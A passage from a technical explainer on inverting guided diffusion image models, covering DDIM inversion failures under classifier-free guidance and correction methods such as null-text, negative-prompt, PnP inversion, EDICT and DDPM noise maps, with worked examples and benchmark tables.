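This is smallest where the two changes offset each other best. If x_c and x_∅ are equally long and at right angles, the best scale is 0.5. The right-angle assumption looks doubtful because the same network makes both predictions from the same latent, so they should usually change in similar ways. In the experiments, the best scale did vary between images. For one portrait, inverting and sampling at w = 1 gave more than twice the latent error of w = 0. For a picture of a cat, w = 1 was better than w = 0, and w = 0.8 was better still. On average,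 w = 0.5 was slightly better than w = 1, by 0.14 decibels, but it requires a second run of the network at each step.

The best guidance scale for inverting an image may differ from the one that produced it. *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM* (2024) shows an image generated in 30 steps at w = 7.5, then inverted and resampled with different combinations of scales. Using w = 0 in both directions gave the most faithful copy. A deterministic sampler at w = 0 reaches that image from a different starting noise, along a path that is easier to trace backwards.

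### The one-number example with a prompt

The single-number "image" from the previous section can show both failures. As before, the whole training set is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers that match some prompt also have mean 0, but their variance is 0.25. The sampler again takes one step from α = 0.5 to α = 0.9.

At a noisy value x, the ideal null prediction is 0.707x, as before. The ideal prompt prediction is 1.131x. It is larger because the clean numbers are smaller under the prompt, so more of x is noise on average. The gap is 0.424x, so the guided prediction is (0.707 + 0.424w)x.

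Fixed-point iteration, which repeats the inversion update until it settles, multiplies its error on each pass by a factor k. Here the factor is 0.471 times the coefficient of x in the prediction:

$$k = 0.333 + 0.2\,w$$

At w = 1, each pass multiplies the error by 0.53, so the iteration converges, though somewhat more slowly than in the example without a prompt. At w = 7.5, the factor is 1.83. Starting from 1, the passes give 2.58, 5.47 and 10.78, moving further each time from the correct answer, −0.894. The iteration converges only when w is below 3.33. Damping does not help above that value, because each partial step still goes in the wrong direction.

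The sampling step multiplies x by (1 − k)/0.745, which is 0.626 at w = 1 and −1.118 at w = 7.5. At the limit, w = 3.33, this factor is 0, so every starting value ends at 0 and no inversion method can determine which one was used. Verbii's guarantee of a unique solution would apply to either prediction alone, since both are ideal here, but it does not apply to their extrapolated mixture, because the mixture is not the ideal noise predictor for these data.

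Inverting at one guidance scale and sampling at another also causes a large reconstruction error. The exact inverse of 1 at w = 1 is 1/0.626 = 1.597. Sampling from there at w = 7.5 returns −1.79, which has the wrong sign and too large a magnitude.

These results come from a single, deliberately coarse step. A real 50-step sampler would cover this stretch in several smaller steps, and splitting it into just three brings k below 0.9 throughout, even at w = 7.5. Comparing different step counts most clearly separates the two failures. In the table, the original number is always 1. The columns with equal scales use one pass of DDIM inversion per step, with the noisier label, while the last column inverts every step exactly.

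| Steps | w = 1 both ways | w = 7.5 both ways | Exact inversion at 1, sampling at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −2.88 | −1.79 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Limit of tiny steps | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |

When inversion and generation use the same guidance scale, the copy approaches the original as the number of steps increases, but much more slowly with guidance on. With 50 steps, the guided copy is 13% too small, while the unguided one is off by less than half a percent. When the scales differ, the copy approaches the wrong number, and adding more steps doesn't correct it.

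The mismatched copies shrink towards 0 because guidance narrows this distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, studied a similar one-dimensional Gaussian with an exact denoiser. They found that guided DDIM sampling produces a smaller variance than both guided sampling with fresh noise and the distribution that guidance supposedly samples from. In the present example, following the curve all the way from pure noise gives numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5 at w = 1, as it should, but 0.0055 at w = 7.5. Reaching 1 at w = 7.5 would require a starting noise of about 181, which a standard Gaussian never produces in practice. Likewise, a starting noise that leads to a given photograph under strong guidance may exist in principle but never be drawn in practice.

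Inversion fails less severely on real photographs. Mokady and colleagues inverted 100 COCO photographs at guidance scales (w) from 1 to 8 and measured the log-likelihood of each starting noise under the standard Gaussian. It fell from roughly −22,800 to −23,200 as w rose, which they interpreted as a loss of editability. That inference is shaky because a genuine Gaussian draw of 16,384 numbers has a log-likelihood of about −23,248 on average, so the noise from strongly guided inversion was closer to typical by this measure. A higher likelihood can mean that the numbers are too small overall.

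The stronger evidence is the copies' PSNR, which fell from around 14 decibels to around 10 as the inversion scale rose. The copies were starting points for an optimisation at w = 7.5, so they were presumably sampled at that scale too. If so, matching the scales made plain DDIM inversion worse, because the magnified step errors outweighed the benefit. A fair test of guided inversion has to solve each step accurately.

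### Which guided images can be inverted

Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues ran such a test in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (July 2026). They used images they had generated with Stable Diffusion v1.4, so they knew the true starting noise and every latent on the way. They combined each of the 700 original prompts from PIE-Bench with the same ten starting noises. For each of the 7,000 pairs, they generated an image in 50 steps, inverted it by fixed-point iteration without damping, and generated it again, using w = 7 throughout. They began the inversion from the final latent, without decoding and re-encoding it, so the autoencoder added no error.

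The average PSNR was 40.6 decibels, but the standard deviation was 20.4 and the scores ranged from 6.1 to 69.6. Half of the images scored above 46 decibels, which means their pixel values were typically off by little more than 1 out of 255. Others were unrecognisable. The correct noise always existed, so the bad copies occurred because the iteration failed to find it.

Zeng and colleagues sorted the prompts by how their ten copies turned out. Easy prompts, such as "a puppy is sitting in a field of dandelions", worked with nearly every starting noise, hard ones failed with nearly every one, and intermediate ones worked with only some. None of the ten noises was good or bad for all prompts. Average PSNR ranged only from 38.9 to 44.3 decibels across noises, but from 11.2 to 64.1 across prompts. The prompt alone explained 38.9% of the variance in PSNR, and the noise alone explained 0.6%. Most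 of the rest must come from how particular prompts and noises combine, though with one copy per pair the analysis can't separate that from other variation.

To explain the differences between prompts, they defined prompt pressure. At each sampling step it is

$$P_t = w\,|k_2(t)|\;\|d(z_t)\|$$

where k_2(t) is the coefficient that multiplies the noise prediction in the DDIM formula. The total over 50 steps measures how hard the prompt pushes the latent away from where the null prediction would take it. Averaged over the noises for each prompt, total pressure had a correlation of −0.69 with PSNR. For individual pairs the correlation was −0.46. Ten prompts from each group show where the correlation comes from:

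| Group | Mean PSNR | Standard deviation | Mean total pressure | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.6 | 2.9 | 24.3 | −0.15 |
| Intermediate | 40.1 | 23.5 | 42.4 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 11.8 | 3.0 | 65.0 | −0.16 |

Pressure separates the groups well but is almost useless for predicting results within a group. With the prompt "a plant against a wall", two starting noises had total pressures of 22.26 and 22.14, yet one copy scored 8.6 decibels and the other 64.5. Zeng and colleagues also looked at how pressure was spread over the 50 steps, including its peaks and concentration, and found no consistent difference between successes and failures.

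This is roughly what we would expect from the constant-gap argument. Pressure measures the size of the gap, but a large gap does no harm by itself when the scales match. Prompts with large gaps probably tend to have gaps that also change quickly, which would produce the correlation across prompts. Within one prompt, it matters more how strongly the guided prediction responds to a small change in the latent, because that determines whether the iteration converges. A single step that is too sensitive could ruin an inversion while barely changing the total pressure.

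The content of a prompt affects reconstruction more than its grammar does. "A squirrel is sitting on top of a wooden fence" had an average PSNR of 14.2 decibels, and "a yellow apple sitting on top of a wooden table" averaged 44.6. When Zeng and colleagues combined 14 subjects with a range of settings, the subject explained 25% of the variance in PSNR and the setting 3%. Squirrels reconstructed poorly in every setting, averaging 15.0 decibels, while dogs averaged 47.7. Rewording sometimes helped. Ten paraphrases of a cat on a wooden table ranged from 30.3 to 54.3 decibels, but no paraphrase of the squirrel prompt got above 17.1. The large gap between squirrels and dogs remains unexplained.

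Their final procedure, SkipInv, starts the inversion at a guidance scale of w = 7 and lowers w only when a step fails to converge even with damping. It then retries the step at the lower value, which also applies to all the remaining, noisier steps. Sampling then uses the recorded scales in reverse order. They compared SkipInv with AIDI, an earlier iterative method, using the negative logarithm of the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed latents, where higher is better.

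| Method | Reconstruction score | PSNR of edited picture against source |
|---|---|---|
| AIDI, inverted at 1 and sampled at 7 | 1.82 | 17.6 |
| AIDI, 7 both ways | 9.83 | 20.9 |
| SkipInv | 12.21 | 22.3 |
| Editing from the true starting noise | – | 22.8 |

If the logarithm is natural, matching the scales cut the squared error by a factor of about 3,000, and relaxing guidance at unstable steps cut it by another factor of 11. The edits kept more of the source picture and followed the new prompt no less closely. SkipInv has an advantage in this comparison because sampling also uses the lowered scales, which makes the problem somewhat easier. But lowering w at selected steps would not have helped this much if the failures were spread evenly along the path.

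The model generated the images in these experiments at the same guidance scale, which is the most favourable case. The high scores show that accurate inversion is possible under strong guidance, but they don't establish that it is possible for photographs, which the model did not generate.

### A rival account: leaving the data manifold

Chung and colleagues give a different explanation. Latents that decode to natural-looking pictures form a tiny part of all possible latents, called the data manifold. With w between 0 and 1, the guided estimate of the clean latent lies between the null estimate and the prompt estimate, so it stays on the manifold if the manifold is roughly flat in that region. With w = 7.5, the estimate lies far beyond both and can leave the manifold. The sampler then adds back guided noise, which is also extrapolated and pushes the next latent off course again. On this account,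 extrapolation causes both poor inversion and oversaturated colours.

Their remedy, CFG++, changes two things in the DDIM step:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0^{\lambda} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

In CFG++, the clean estimate uses the null prediction plus λ times the gap between the conditional and null predictions, with λ between 0 and 1, so it interpolates between the two. The sampler then adds back the null prediction as noise. Chung and colleagues matched each of five λ values to the ordinary guidance scale that gave the most similar images. For λ = 0.6, this was w = 7.5. At these matched settings, CFG++ reconstructed 5,000 COCO photographs more accurately than ordinary guidance across the whole range they tried. Early in sampling, the clean estimates jumped suddenly and showed intense colours under ordinary guidance but developed smoothly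 under CFG++.

These results fit the manifold account, but they fit the account based on changes in the gap as well. Chung and colleagues' own formula for the inversion error contains the change in the gap, multiplied by w or by λ, and no distance from any manifold. They also acknowledge that CFG++ is equivalent to ordinary guidance with a scale that varies over time. In terms of the noise-to-signal ratio, that scale works out as

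$$w_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 - s_{t-1}/s_t}$$

The denominator is Verbii's upper limit on the fixed-point factor k for an ideal predictor. CFG++ therefore lowers the guidance scale on exactly the steps that are long relative to the noise level, where a strong scale would most easily push k above 1. For the coarse step in the example, w_t is 1.5λ, so it never exceeds 1.5 and k stays below 0.64. With 50 steps in Stable Diffusion v1, the scale starts at roughly 9λ, rises to about 16λ halfway and drops towards the end. CFG++ thus avoids extrapolating the clean estimate and also reduces the step errors, so we can't tell from its success which of the two mattered.

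The accounts predict different effects from using finer steps. Suppose we keep w at 7.5 in both directions and increase the number of steps from 50 to 500. The clean estimates are still extrapolated by the same factor, so the copies should stay poor if leaving the manifold ruins inversion. If the harm comes from how much the gap changes within a step, the copies should improve steadily, as they do in the one-number example.

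Zeng and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the manifold account. All 7,000 of their images were generated with extrapolation at w = 7, and half were recovered almost perfectly. But the paths for squirrel images may have strayed further from the manifold than those for puppy images, and nobody measured that. A stronger test would measure, at every step, how far the clean estimate lies from ordinary image latents and how sensitive the guided prediction is to its input. The two noises for "a plant against a wall" would be a good first case, since total pressure doesn't distinguish them.

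Both accounts may be right, with the latent first leaving the manifold and the gap then changing erratically because networks are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. To separate these stages, one could add the same fixed vector to every noise prediction, in both inversion and sampling, and make it large enough to push the latents off the manifold. The vector itself cancels in the round trip, so if the reconstructions still got worse, leaving the manifold would have to be making the network's own predictions more sensitive. The measurements at each step would show that increase.

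## Null-text inversion and other ways to correct the guided path

Null-text inversion, which Mokady and colleagues introduced in November 2022, first inverts a photograph without guidance, which works fairly well, and then corrects the guided sampler at every step so that it retraces the same latents. It gives accurate copies but needs about a minute of optimisation per photograph, and most later methods are designed to avoid that delay.

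### The null-text algorithm

The user supplies a photograph and a caption, which the encoders turn into z_0 and c. The algorithm then has four steps.

1. Run DDIM inversion at w = 1 and keep every latent on the way, from z*_0 to z*_T. These latents form the reference path, which Mokady and colleagues call the pivot.
2. Set w to 7.5 and start the sampler from z*_T with the ordinary null embedding.
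3. Take a trial guided step and measure the squared distance between the latent it reaches and the reference latent z*_{t−1}. Adjust the null embedding by gradient descent to reduce this distance, and repeat up to 10 times.
4. Save the result as ∅_t and take the step with it. Then move on to the next noise level, using ∅_t as the first guess for the next embedding.

Step 3 solves

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\|z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, c)\big\|_2^2$$

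where z̄_t is the latent that the corrected sampler has reached. It is important to continue from z̄_t and not from the reference latent. During editing the sampler has only its own latents to work with, so embeddings fitted to the reference latents would leave earlier errors uncorrected. The algorithm returns one starting noise and 50 null embeddings, and the user can then reword the caption and sample with the same embeddings.

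The guidance formula shows what the optimisation has to achieve. Let e* be the noise prediction that the inversion used to get from z*_{t−1} to z*_t. If the sampler is exactly at z*_t, it will return to z*_{t−1} when the guided prediction equals e*, which requires

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing_t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - e^*}{w-1}$$

In the earlier example, the null prediction was 0.20, the prompt prediction 0.30 and the guided prediction 0.95. If the inversion used 0.28 for this step, the null prediction has to rise from 0.20 to 0.30 + 0.02/6.5 = 0.303, so that the guided prediction becomes 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.303 = 0.28. The optimisation moves the null prediction almost onto the prompt prediction, which removes nearly all the guidance until the user changes the caption.

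Mokady and colleagues also tried optimising the prompt embedding in the same way. The copies were about as good, but the edits were worse. Their editing method, Prompt-to-Prompt, keeps the layout of a picture by reusing the cross-attention weights that link each word to a region. When they optimised the prompt embedding, visual information tended to collect in one or a few of its vectors, and the links became less accurate. In a picture of goats in a desert, changing "desert" to "forest" distorted the goats' heads. Optimising the null embedding does not change the caption's vectors, so a single inversion can be reused for any number of edits.

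### Settings and ablations

Mokady and colleagues used Stable Diffusion with 50 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, and stopped optimizing a step early if its loss fell to 10⁻⁵. One inversion took 40 to 120 seconds on an A100 GPU, and each later edit took about 10 seconds. On 100 captioned COCO photographs, 500 updates per image brought the PSNR close to the autoencoder's limit, and 250 gave good reconstructions.

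They also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The reference path was essential. When they built a path by mixing a single random noise array into the photograph at every level, the optimisation started much further from its target and converged slowly. When they drew new noise for every update, the copies were worse than those of plain DDIM inversion. A single null embedding shared by all 50 steps reproduced the photograph accurately, but took 7,500 updates, or about half an hour.

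Even when Mokady and colleagues gave the photographs captions drawn at random from the dataset, the optimisation reconstructed the photographs almost as well as the autoencoder allows. The formula above suggests that this works because the reference path was traced with the same wrong caption, and a sampler that cancels its guidance can follow that path back whatever the caption is. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the caption fits the picture. For editing, though, the caption has to mention whatever the user wants to change.

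"Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models" reports a study in which 50 people judged which of four editing methods best applied the requested change while preserving the rest of the photograph. Null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt received 65.1% of the votes, and the runner-up, Text2LIVE, 16.6%. None of the other three methods inverts the photograph into a text-to-image diffusion model, so the result compares editing systems more than inversion methods.

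### Negative-prompt inversion

If the null prediction ends up so close to the prompt prediction, the optimisation may be unnecessary. Miyake, Iohara and colleagues (2023), in *Negative-prompt Inversion*, assume that the network predicts the same noise at neighbouring latents, as DDIM inversion already does. Then e* equals the prompt prediction at z_t, the fraction in the formula is zero, and the null prediction should equal the prompt prediction. The simplest way to arrange this is to use the prompt embedding c as the null embedding. The guided prediction becomes

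$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big] = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

During reconstruction, the guidance term in negative-prompt inversion cancels at any guidance scale w, so the method is equivalent to DDIM inversion and sampling at w = 1, with the usual step errors.

It differs from unguided sampling only when the user supplies a new caption c′:

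$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big]$$

Guidance now pushes from the old caption towards the new one. If the model predicts 0.30 with the old caption and 0.32 with the new one, the sampler uses 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.45. Where the two predictions are the same, there is no difference to amplify. The name comes from the common practice of replacing the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" that describes what the user doesn't want to see. Here, the old caption replaces the empty prompt.

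Miyake and colleagues prove that matching the two predictions is optimal for a perfect network trained on a single sample, but acknowledge that these conditions are far from practice. They therefore also ran null-text inversion on 100 COCO photographs and examined the optimised embeddings. Over most of the path, the predictions from these embeddings were closer to those from the photograph's own caption than to those from other photographs' captions. This no longer held near the clean end, where predictions have little effect on the image.

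The same photographs give a direct comparison of the copies, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 50 steps:

| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion, sampled with guidance | 14.05 | 0.528 | 4.6 |
| Negative-prompt inversion | 23.38 | 0.160 | 4.6 |
| Null-text inversion | 26.11 | 0.075 | 130 |

Negative-prompt inversion achieves most of null-text inversion's improvement without the extra time. But it failed badly on some photographs that null-text inversion reproduced well. In its copies, people vanished or turned into someone else, a skier lost a pole, and a duck broke up into scattered pieces. Using more sampling steps improved the copy of the duck, as one would expect if DDIM inversion's step errors caused the failure. With 500 steps, the average quality approached that of null-text inversion, and the inversion still took only 46 seconds.

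### What 2.96 million numbers can carry

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1 always returns 77 vectors of 768 numbers. For an empty prompt, they stand for a start marker, an end marker and 75 units of padding. Null-text inversion optimises all of them at each of the 50 steps and has to store

$$50 \times 77 \times 768 = 2{,}956{,}800$$

numbers, about 180 times the 16,384 of the image latent. At four bytes each they take up 11.8 megabytes, while the uncompressed photograph takes up 0.8. Even the single embedding that needed half an hour of optimisation contains 59,136 numbers, 3.6 times as many as the latent.

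The embeddings therefore have ample capacity to hold details of the photograph that are missing from both the caption and the starting noise. The count of numbers in them is only an upper limit on how much they carry, because they affect the image only through the cross-attention layers, and 10 updates per step search only a small part of the possible values.

Miyake and colleagues' table gives a better idea of how much of this room matters. The DDIM and null-text copies share the same weights and caption, and start from the same kind of inverted noise, so the gain of 12 decibels has to come through the embeddings. Cancelling the guidance alone provides about 9 of the 12, and requires no stored numbers beyond the caption's embedding. The remaining 2.7 decibels, a cut of about a quarter in the typical pixel error, come from fitting the embeddings to the particular photograph. The fitted embeddings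 correct errors that DDIM inversion made along its path, and nobody could work out those corrections from the caption.

### PnP inversion: storing the corrections directly

If the aim is to put the sampler back on the reference path, one can simply move it there. Ju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Inversion*, do this by adding three lines of code to an editing program. They published the method in 2024 as *PnP Inversion*, where PnP stands for plug-and-play. (An editing method called Plug-and-Play is something else.)

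Of the two sampling processes that editing programs run side by side, one rebuilds the photograph from its old caption. At each step, PnP inversion computes how far this rebuilding process has missed the reference path:

$$o_{t-1} = z^*_{t-1} - \text{DDIM}_w(z_t, t, c)$$

Here DDIM_w is an ordinary guided sampling step. The program adds this offset to the rebuilding process's latent, making it equal to z*_{t−1}, and doesn't apply it to the editing process. After the last step, the rebuilding process's latent is z_0, so only the autoencoder's error remains.

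The 50 offsets contain 819,200 numbers, fewer than the null embeddings, but they directly encode the path to the photograph. The same procedure would return z_0 even if the network's weights were random, because the offsets correct for whatever the network predicts. A perfect copy made this way is useful for editing, but it isn't evidence of what the model can generate.

Ju and colleagues' main criticism of null-text inversion is that it uses the same optimised embeddings to reconstruct the photograph and to edit it. They tested this by running null-text inversion as usual but using the ordinary null embedding for the edit. The edits matched the new caption better and preserved slightly less of the background. This fits the formula for the null prediction, because embeddings that cancel the guidance for the old caption also keep the edited picture close to the photograph, even when the user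 wants it to change.

### Noise map guidance

Cho and colleagues also steer the sampler towards the reference path, but they pull it in that direction without forcing it all the way. They call the reference latents noise maps. At each step, the method first works out where an unconditional step would land, z′_{t−1}, and measures its distance from the reference latent. It then uses the gradient of that distance to alter the null prediction:

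$$\epsilon_N = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s_g\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\big\|z'_{t-1} - z^*_{t-1}\big\|_1$$

A DDIM step subtracts a multiple of the predicted noise, so adding the gradient here moves the latent to shorten the distance, with a strength set by s_g. Cho and colleagues then amplify the change as in classifier-free guidance, by extrapolating from the null prediction through ε_N with a scale of 10, and take a step. Finally, they apply an ordinary text-guided step to the new latent as if it were still at level t, an approximation they justify by its results.

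Noise map guidance needs one backward pass through the network per step to compute its gradient, while null-text inversion may need ten. On 100 COCO photographs, noise map guidance took 6 seconds and null-text inversion took 105. Noise map guidance had a mean squared error about 2% lower and an LPIPS about 5% higher, so the copies were of roughly equal quality.

Cho and colleagues argue that a null embedding can't capture the spatial layout of a photograph because it is a one-dimensional vector, whereas a noise map has the same layout as the image. This seems too strong. The embedding consists of 77 vectors, and cross-attention mixes them in different proportions at every position, so it can affect the left and right sides of a picture differently. The nearly equal reconstruction scores are also evidence against the argument.

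Noise map guidance has more support for edits. In a study with 50 participants and 40 sets of edited pictures, it was the most popular choice in 29 sets, and null-text inversion in 4. It also scored higher on changes of pose and viewpoint, where layout matters most. But null-text inversion did better on local edits such as swapping an object (0.913 against 0.896) in a test where a model answers questions about the edited picture. Part of noise map guidance's advantage may also come from where the correction applies, since Cho and colleagues, like Ju and colleagues, correct only the rebuilding process.

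### Comparison on PIE-Bench

Miyake and colleagues reported a PSNR of 23.4 decibels for negative-prompt inversion, 6 decibels lower than Chen and colleagues measured for essentially the same procedure on other COCO photographs. This gap is larger than most differences between methods, so methods can be compared fairly only within a single experiment.

Ju and colleagues built PIE-Bench for this purpose, and Qian and colleagues also used it. Its natural and artificial images cover ten kinds of edit, such as adding an object, changing a colour or replacing the background. One AI model captioned most of the images and another wrote the requested edits. People then corrected the text and marked the region that each edit should change. After an edit, PSNR compares only the area outside that region with the original, while CLIP similarity measures how well the content inside the region matches the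 new caption.

The table gives their results with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 50 steps. The first PSNR column is for copies made with the original caption, and the next two columns are for Prompt-to-Prompt edits. The times include both inversion and editing.

| Method | PSNR of copy | PSNR after edit | CLIP similarity after edit | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 17.76 | 17.87 | 22.44 | – |
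| Negative-prompt inversion | 27.73 | 26.21 | 21.87 | 18 |
| Null-text inversion | 30.17 | 27.03 | 21.86 | 148 |
| Null-text, rebuilding process only | – | 26.39 | 22.11 | – |
| PnP inversion | 30.57 | 27.22 | 22.10 | 28 |

PnP inversion recovers the image latent exactly, so its 30.57 decibels is the autoencoder's limit on these images. Null-text inversion comes within 0.4 decibels of that limit, so a better inversion could improve reconstruction only slightly. Negative-prompt inversion falls 2.8 decibels short because of DDIM inversion's step errors.

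After editing, the methods' scores are much closer. PnP inversion beats null-text inversion by only 0.2 decibels and 0.24 points of CLIP similarity, and the null-text scores varied slightly with the graphics processor. PnP inversion's clearest advantage is speed, as it is five times faster. Qian and colleagues reached 25.75 decibels on the same benchmark by turning guidance off for the rebuilding process, so most of the improvement over plain DDIM inversion requires no correction.

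DDIM inversion has the highest CLIP similarity but is by far the worst at preserving the photograph. An image that keeps little of the original can match the new caption more easily, so neither CLIP similarity nor a preservation score means much without the other. Ju and colleagues saw the same conflict when they corrected the editing process with its own offsets. Background PSNR rose to 27.66, but CLIP similarity fell to 20.27 because the correction was undoing the edit.

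They also varied the guidance scale used for the initial inversion. PnP inversion rebuilds the photograph equally well at every scale, since the offsets correct any error, but the quality of the edits depended heavily on the scale. With an editing scale of 7.5, inverting at 1 gave the scores in the table, and inverting at 2.5 did very slightly better. Inverting at 7.5 lowered the background PSNR to 22.76 and the CLIP similarity to 19.42. Perfect reconstruction evidently isn't enough for good edits, which also need suitable starting noise and a suitable reference path.

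Ju and colleagues found smaller gains from PnP inversion with other editing methods. Using it instead of plain DDIM inversion raised background PSNR by 0.5 decibels for MasaCtrl, 1.1 for pix2pix-zero and 0.2 for Plug-and-Play. These methods use the original picture in different ways, and much of their remaining error probably comes from the editing itself. Ju and colleagues concede that edits still often fail and that better inversion can't fix this.

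The comparison predates noise map guidance, so the table doesn't include it. More recently, *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (Reimann, Buchheim and Döllner, 2026) adapted null-text inversion for use with an additional network that lets users adjust features such as line width with a slider. The method computes an edit from the difference between two noise predictions, one at the chosen strength and one at strength zero. To edit photographs, it optimises the embedding for strength zero, which plays much the same part as the null embedding in ordinary guidance. The paper also tested optimising the null-text embedding at the same time. In the example shown, this brought the copy closer to the photograph, but moving the slider for the darkest tones no longer produced the intended change.

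## Inversion that is exact by construction, and inversion in flow models

DDIM inversion introduces errors because each step needs a noise prediction at a latent it hasn't computed yet. PnP inversion stores these errors and corrects them to recover the image latent. Other methods avoid them by redesigning the sampler, recording the noise that a random sampler adds, or searching for the missing latent. Flow models can make the search easier because their paths from noise to image are straighter.

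### Coupled updates

Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, run two copies of the latent through the sampler, z_t and y_t, and use each copy to predict the noise for the other. Write the ordinary DDIM sampling step as A_t times the latent plus B_t times the noise prediction. One pair of EDICT steps is then

$$z_{t-1} = A_t z_t + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t), \qquad y_{t-1} = A_t y_t + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t)$$

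To reverse the pair, begin with the second equation. Its noise prediction came from z_{t−1}, which is available, so one can compute the same prediction again and solve for y_t. That makes y_t available for the first equation:

$$y_t = \frac{y_{t-1} - B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t)}{A_t}, \qquad z_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t)}{A_t}$$

Both directions evaluate the network at the same two latents, so the method never has to invert the network itself. The algebra works for any network, trained or not, and for guided predictions at any guidance scale. Wallace and colleagues took the idea from normalizing flows, an older kind of generative model whose layers split their input in half and use one half to transform the other.

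The one-number example with a prompt shows how this works at w = 7.5, where fixed-point iteration diverged. In that step A is 1.342, and the noise term is −2.460 times the other copy. If both copies start at 1, z becomes 1.342 − 2.460 = −1.118, and y becomes 1.342 + 2.460 × 1.118 = 4.092. Reversing the step recovers y = (4.092 − 2.750)/1.342 = 1 first, and then z = (−1.118 + 2.460)/1.342 = 1.

The reversal is perfect, but the two copies, which should be nearly the same picture, have ended up at −1.118 and 4.092. The same thing happens in Stable Diffusion with 50 steps and distorts the images. Wallace and colleagues therefore mix the copies after every step:

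$$z \leftarrow p\,z + (1-p)\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow p\,y + (1-p)\,z$$

where the second update uses the new z. This is reversible too, by solving for y first and then for z. Each round of mixing multiplies the difference between the copies by p². At the usual setting, p = 0.93, fifty rounds shrink the difference about 1,400-fold. Inversion has to undo the mixing, so it enlarges the difference by the same factor, along with any rounding errors. At p = 0.9 the factor would be about 38,000. Wallace and colleagues run the calculation in double precision for this reason, and they found that the copies drift apart during inversion when p is too small.

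EDICT was tested on the 5,000 validation images of COCO with Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the reported average squared errors, converted to PSNR in decibels.

| Steps | EDICT, with or without caption | DDIM inversion, no caption | DDIM inversion, full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 9.8 |
| 200 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 9.0 |

EDICT reaches the autoencoder's limit every time. In the last column, guided DDIM inversion made slightly worse copies with 20 times as many steps, so changes in the gap between the prompt and null predictions are probably not the only reason guidance breaks it. Wallace and colleagues also compared the direction of the gap from one step to the next. At high noise levels it changed erratically with 50 steps, and it was still erratic over large stretches with 200. This fits the other explanation, that strong guidance takes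 the latents off the data manifold.

EDICT needs twice as many network calls as DDIM. It also returns two arrays of noise. Ordinary generation starts with two identical arrays, but the two obtained from a photograph usually differ a little, so ordinary generation would never start from that pair. Plain DDIM is also not guaranteed to reproduce the photograph from either array.

*Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) removes the extra network calls by coupling successive latents on a single path. It computes z_{t−1} as a weighted sum of z_t, z_{t+1} and the noise prediction at z_t, an equation that is just as easy to solve for z_{t+1}. *Rex* (2025) connects these samplers to a longer line of work on reversible ODE solvers. It cites a 2024 proof that EDICT's error per step shrinks only in proportion to the step length, so taking more, shorter steps need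 not bring its path closer to the true curve. For that reason it calls EDICT generally unsuitable in practice, which seems harsh because Wallace and colleagues got nearly the same pictures from EDICT as from DDIM at 50 steps.

### Storing the sampler's noise

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh noise at every step:

$$z_{t-1} = \mu_t(z_t) + \sigma_t\, n_t$$

Here μ_t(z_t) is the part the network determines, n_t is an array of random numbers and σ_t sets its strength. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2023) recovers these arrays, called noise maps, for a given photograph as follows.

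1. Make a noisy version of the image latent z_0 at every level, using the noising formula and drawing new noise each time. This gives z_1 to z_T.
2. For each level, compute the noise map that takes the sampler from z_t to z_{t−1}:

$$n_t = \frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

3. Keep z_T and all the noise maps.

Sampling with the noise maps reproduces the image exactly, because putting n_t into the sampling step gives μ_t(z_t) + z_{t−1} − μ_t(z_t) = z_{t−1}, and the network's contribution cancels. A noise map is the offset of PnP inversion divided by σ_t, except that PnP inversion measures its offsets from a DDIM path and doesn't apply them to the edit. Here, the user edits the image by changing the caption and sampling with the same noise maps.

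Any sequence of latents that ends in z_0 will reconstruct the image, even a sequence of unrelated pictures, but the choice of sequence matters a great deal for editing. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found that noise maps with the statistics of ordinary sampling work badly for editing. Even when they generated an image themselves and knew its true noise, changing the prompt while keeping the noise altered the layout. Their method draws new noise at each level, so neighbouring latents lie further apart than in ordinary sampling and the noise maps between them have to be larger. These larger maps hold more of the picture's structure. They are also negatively correlated from one step to the next, unlike ordinary sampling noise, yet they give better edits.

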